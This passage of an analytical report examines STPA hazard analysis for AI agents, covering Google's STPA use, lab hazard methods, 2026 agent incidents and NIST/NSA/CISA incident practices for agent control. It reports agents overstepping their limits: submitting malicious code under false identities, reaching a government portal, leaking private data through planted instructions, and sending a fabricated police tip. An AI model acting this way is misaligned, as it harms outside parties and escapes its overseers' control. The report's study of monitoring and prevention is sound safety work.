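Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking, but nobody has measured the real values for hazard analysis. The best evidence he cites is from outside safety engineering. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability. The theory is still plausible, and acting on it takes little effort. The person can write an analysis first and then ask the model what is missing, or the person and the model can produce separate analyses for somebody to merge. Siddique warns that the person may still defer to the model too readily when its output conflicts with their own analysis.

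### Redoing the analysis when a tool is added

All the experiments in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* together cost tens of dollars in model fees, so a team could run an analysis after every change to the tool list. Redoing the whole analysis from scratch would be a poor idea, however, because the new version would differ from the old in hundreds of places unrelated to the new tool, and a reviewer could easily miss the one important change. When Tetteh and colleagues compared two models' analyses of one system, only 22% of the UCAs matched by wording. About 75% matched by a looser measure of meaning, which they regard as an upper limit.

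It makes more sense to keep the existing records and ask the model only about what the new tool affects. For `share_calendar`, that means the four new slots, the six new pairs of tools and the old UCAs that might need rewording. The analyst would fill in the new slots before seeing the model's answers. Several runs, preferably with different models, would make the results depend less on chance.

None of these experiments tested an update of this kind, but a team could test one with an analysis it already trusts. The team would delete `send_email` and everything that refers to it, have the model add the tool back, and compare the result with the hidden original. Recovering the leak in UCA-6 is easier than noticing that Carol, whom the user removed from the meeting, still has to hear about the change, so the second is a better test of the model. The team should use a private analysis, since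 a model may have read the published ones.

On present evidence, a model can draft the new slots and suggest combinations that the analyst hasn't considered, but its draft shouldn't count as the review that the coverage check requires. The reviewer needs a lot of information that isn't in any tool's description, such as whether colleagues rely on the shared calendar or wait for the email, whether the user understood that sharing would expose old appointments as well as new ones, and how bad it would be if a colleague saw the old ones. The reviewer also has to check the model's reason for every slot it marked "not applicable".

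## What industrial use and agent incidents show

Google has used STPA on its own services since 2020 and has published several accounts of the results. In these services, programs adjust quotas or publish road closures by rules that engineers wrote, and no language model chooses the commands. Google's experience is therefore evidence on whether STPA finds real flaws in ordinary software with reasonable effort, but it is much weaker evidence about agents.

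### STPA at Google

In an STPA pilot that Google described in 2021, two engineers worked part-time for five months. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites Google's own assessment that the engineers found defects, and that catching these during design would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

In a USENIX article, Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google explain one outage in STPA's terms. Google gives each internal service a quota of computing resources, and a program called the rightsizer cuts the quota of any service that consistently uses less. The UCA is that the rightsizer cuts a quota below what the service needs. In 2021 the rightsizer received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new quota from that figure. A safety feature delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could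 object, but nobody received notice of it. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage.

Google's engineers had paid close attention to the rightsizer's algorithm but much less to the complicated calculation that supplied its feedback. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that his colleagues often find missing or inadequate feedback when they introduce STPA to a new team. The same problem probably affects agents, since a shortened attendee list or an unseen bounce notice can mislead the calendar agent.

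While Falzone and Treynor Sloss explained an outage that had already happened, *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a flaw in Google Maps that the analysis found before it caused an outage. An outside provider sends Google complete lists of closed roads. A program compares each list with the previous one and sends only the changes to the map. Suppose a new list includes 25th Street, but the command to close it never takes effect on the map. The next list also includes 25th Street, so the program finds no change and never resends the command, and the map continues to show the street as open.

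Klein and colleagues stress that every component worked as designed. The program's process model wrongly assumed that the map always matched the last list. The calendar agent's mustlist could have the same flaw. If the program that sends missing notices compares each attendee list only with the previous one, it will never retry an email that failed. It has to check the mail service's delivery record instead.

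Klein and colleagues report that the road-closure analysis took 26 engineer-hours, compared with months of work to fix the flaw in a running system. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that analyses of some of Google's most complex systems took engineer-weeks each and found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to harm. These figures come from people who promote the method inside the company, and they don't include how many scenarios the analyses missed. Still, they make it hard to argue that STPA is too slow for a software company.

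Finding people to do STPA has been harder. Google's engineers found the Mars Polar Lander example interesting but couldn't see what it had to do with their own systems, so the trainers switched to examples from Google. In an early course, seven participants each modelled a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about all seven to help. Only about half the people who registered for a later three-day workshop came, and most attendees never tried STPA on their own system. Holthaus still expects a team to need an STPA expert to join the analysis, and a small company building a calendar agent may not have one.

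Training continued in March 2026, when Klein, Barroso and Holtaus offered an afternoon session to engineers from other companies (*STPA for Software Workshop*, 2026). In slides from the same month, MIT PSAS (2026), the MIT partnership that promotes Leveson's methods, listed Google Maps, Google Cloud and the self-driving car company Waymo as users. It also proposed using STPA to choose which parts of a system to break on purpose during tests, so that the tests exercise the constraints that matter for safety.

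### What AI laboratories say about their methods

The use of STPA at Google Maps doesn't show that Google's AI researchers use it on agents. Mylius reviewed how the safety frameworks available in 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI described the search for hazards. They mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. A later framework or system card may name one, and a company may use one without publishing it.

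Material from 2026 gives only a partial update. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a prototype that reviews coding agents' work after the fact and classifies each flagged event by the company's own threat taxonomy. According to eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents* (2026), the roadmap behind this work borrows from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

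A catalogue of this kind helps reviewers recognise familiar attacks. It is less likely to help them find failures that involve no attacker, such as an attendee not being told that a meeting has moved. But Google DeepMind has reviewed a million coding tasks, so it has a record of what agents actually do, which the paper analyses lack. It has also used the research to build a live monitor for the Gemini Spark agent, and live monitoring makes a correct intervention less likely to come too late.

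Mylius recommends that laboratories publish their hazard analysis methods and try STPA on one threat first. One or two people would carry out the analysis, compare their findings with those of the laboratory's current process and record the cost. The result would be far more informative than another analysis by outsiders, especially if the laboratory published the hazards that its current process found and STPA missed.

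### Four incidents as unsafe control actions

Agents have already caused incidents that an analyst can consider alongside STPA. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, cites roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. All of the actions occurred during training or evaluation, and about half reached an outside party. The writer's own tally is over 80 incidents. Mitiga sells protection to companies that might become victims, so it has an interest in a high count.

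The table gives a UCA for each of three incidents from 2026 and for the earlier GitHub case, in which an agent followed planted instructions. The wording of the UCAs and constraints is new.

| Incident | Unsafe control action | Type | Constraint that was missing or not enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub repository | The agent publishes file contents when they come from a private repository and the owner has not approved their release. | Given | Private data must not enter a public place without the owner's approval. |
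| Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | The agent submits code to a real software project when its task covers only an exercise. | Given | The agent must not act on projects or people outside the exercise. |
| Australia's Medicare portal | The agent accesses a government portal when the portal is not part of its task. | Given | The agent must reach only the addresses that its task requires. |
| Anthropic's evaluations | The agent acts against a system when that system is real and outside the test. | Given | A test meant to run offline must not start while the machine can reach the internet. |

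Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, also an opinion piece, describes the British case. The institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. It reported on 4 August that they had taken 19 unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

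Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this isn't a failure rate for agents on the market, because the institute had allowed internet access and switched off some of the providers' safeguards to test the agents at their most capable. The people who designed the exercise knew its limits, but the network didn't enforce them. By October the institute had described further layers of network isolation and real-time monitoring.

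Anthropic's case shows why a constraint shouldn't depend on the model having accurate information. According to *TechRadar*, the company had told its models that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. In STPA's terms, the models had a false process model because their operators had given them false information. A better-behaved model might have detected the problem, but a program that checks the connection before the test begins doesn't rely on the model to do so.

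In the Medicare incident, people committed a second unsafe control action (UCA). OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, so the UCA is that the developer informs the affected agency too late for it to limit the damage. Detection can also be slow. Anthropic said that a fabricated tip one of its models sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July went unnoticed for 72 days. Constraints on the agent's calls wouldn't fix either delay, so the developer also needs constraints that apply after something has gone wrong, like the calendar agent's SC-1.

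All four UCAs in the table are of the "given" type, but this probably reflects what people report more than what agents do. Publishing a private file leaves a trace and a victim, whereas an agent that silently omits a required notice leaves neither, and the attendee may assume that a colleague forgot. A team that derived its constraints only from published incidents would therefore write many blocklists and hardly any mustlists.

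These one-line readings also leave out most of an investigation. Leveson's method for analyzing past accidents is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which Google uses on its own incidents. An investigator using CAST would draw the control structure as it was at the time and work out why the controls were ineffective. In Anthropic's case, that means finding out who was responsible for the network connection and why each party thought it was closed.

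### The American practices of October 2026

Existing rules for security incidents fit such cases badly because they assume that somebody has attacked a computer system. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic and Microsoft both told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the definitions don't cover an authorised agent that causes harm. In slides from May 2026, NIST proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction.

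On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The document calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

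"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent obeys instructions that an outsider planted in a document, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and the event isn't primarily a control incident.

The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. As The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises them, operators should give an agent only the access its task needs and route its network traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict allowlist. They should define each agent's intended boundaries and scope of actions, and plant decoys that reveal when an agent has exceeded them. They should have a policy for shutting agents down, including when a monitor fails, and should check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting.

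Several of these are the kind of enforcement mechanism the calendar agent needs. The practices also call for a structured risk assessment before a run begins, and an STPA could serve as one. Its UCAs would supply the boundaries the operator is supposed to define, and its trace links would record the reason for each boundary.

A control incident and a UCA overlap, but neither contains the other:

| Case | Unsafe control action? | Control incident? |
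|---|---|---|
| An agent in the British tests submits malicious code to a real project. | Yes | Yes |
| The GitHub agent follows planted instructions and publishes private data. | Yes | No, because an adversary directed it |
| The calendar agent mentions the clinic appointment to Bob without being told to. | Yes | Only if the leak is significant and breaks one of the operator's policies |
| The calendar agent doesn't tell Carol that she is no longer in the meeting. | Yes | Probably not, because the agent has taken no action |
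| An engineer leaves an agent with permissions that it doesn't need. | Yes, by the engineer | No, because the agent has taken no action |
| An agent breaks a significant limit on its task, but this leads to none of the listed hazards. | No, unless the list is missing a hazard | Yes |

Another difference is that a control incident has already happened, whereas a UCA may never have occurred. STPA's hazard is closer to the near-miss. Google's rightsizer was in a hazardous state for weeks before the wrong quota took effect, and anyone who noticed the problem in time could have reported a near-miss.

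The agencies' most debatable choice is to include the cause in the definition. *Eurasia Review* points out that different causes may require different investigations even when the results look alike. That is a good reason to record the cause, but a poor basis for deciding which actions to prevent, because the constraint is the same either way. A response team may also not know the cause on the first day, when it can see only that a private file has become public.

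Other guidance may cover the cases that this definition leaves out. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its general incident guidance, with one part covering cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another covering misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A company that deploys agents should then read the documents together. Otherwise, it may prepare for agents that depart from their instructions but not for agents that follow instructions from someone else.

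The *TechRadar* piece objects that the practices are written for laboratories, although the outside parties harmed so far were neither training nor evaluating an agent. It also criticises the list of places to monitor, which includes the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network but omits the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The second objection is strong for the calendar agent, which calls the mail service through a valid account. The mail service's own log is therefore the best independent record of what the agent sent, and the agent can't rewrite it.

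### Naming the action before the event

The UCAs for these incidents were easy to write because the outcomes were known. An analyst with only the test plan might have missed that an agent could contact a real maintainer, or might have listed it among hundreds of other scenarios and never returned to it.

Google's pilot has the same weakness. Its engineers judged that earlier analysis would probably have prevented four incidents, but that would have required the analysis to find the flaws and someone to fix them in time. *The demon of the gaps*, a post on the software reliability blog Surfing Complexity, warns against treating the share of past incidents that a technique would have prevented as a forecast of its benefit, and instead says that reliability work improves the odds. The road-closure flaw is better evidence because engineers could confirm it by reading the design, without an outage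 to guide them, though an ordinary design review might also have found it.

Vague entries make hindsight more misleading. "The agent acts outside its task" matches nearly every incident of 2026, but it deserves little credit as a prediction because almost any analyst would have included it and no program can enforce it as written. A fair score would count an entry only if it led to a constraint specific enough to have stopped the event.

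One published analysis predates these incidents. In September 2025, Mylius listed hazards for an agent working inside an AI company, including that the agent creates unauthorised communication channels or installs backdoors in code. Agents later did or attempted things resembling both. However, Mylius took the hazards from an assumed threat model rather than discovering them through STPA. His six example losses all fall on the company, and he places the internet outside the system's boundary. Within those limits, the Australian portal or the open-source maintainer would matter mainly as a source of legal trouble or bad publicity for the company. Mylius notes that a full analysis might include losses to other stakeholders.

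In a proper test of STPA, analysts must finish their analysis before they learn the outcome. They could receive the pre-deployment designs of several agent systems without knowing which later had incidents. The set should include systems that had none, because otherwise an analyst who lists every conceivable action as unsafe will seem to have predicted everything.

A laboratory could also run the test on its next evaluation. One or two people would analyse the setup, fix their list of UCAs and loss scenarios beforehand, and compare it with the log afterwards. For an evaluation like Anthropic's, they would check whether the list included "The operator starts the test when the machine can reach the internet."
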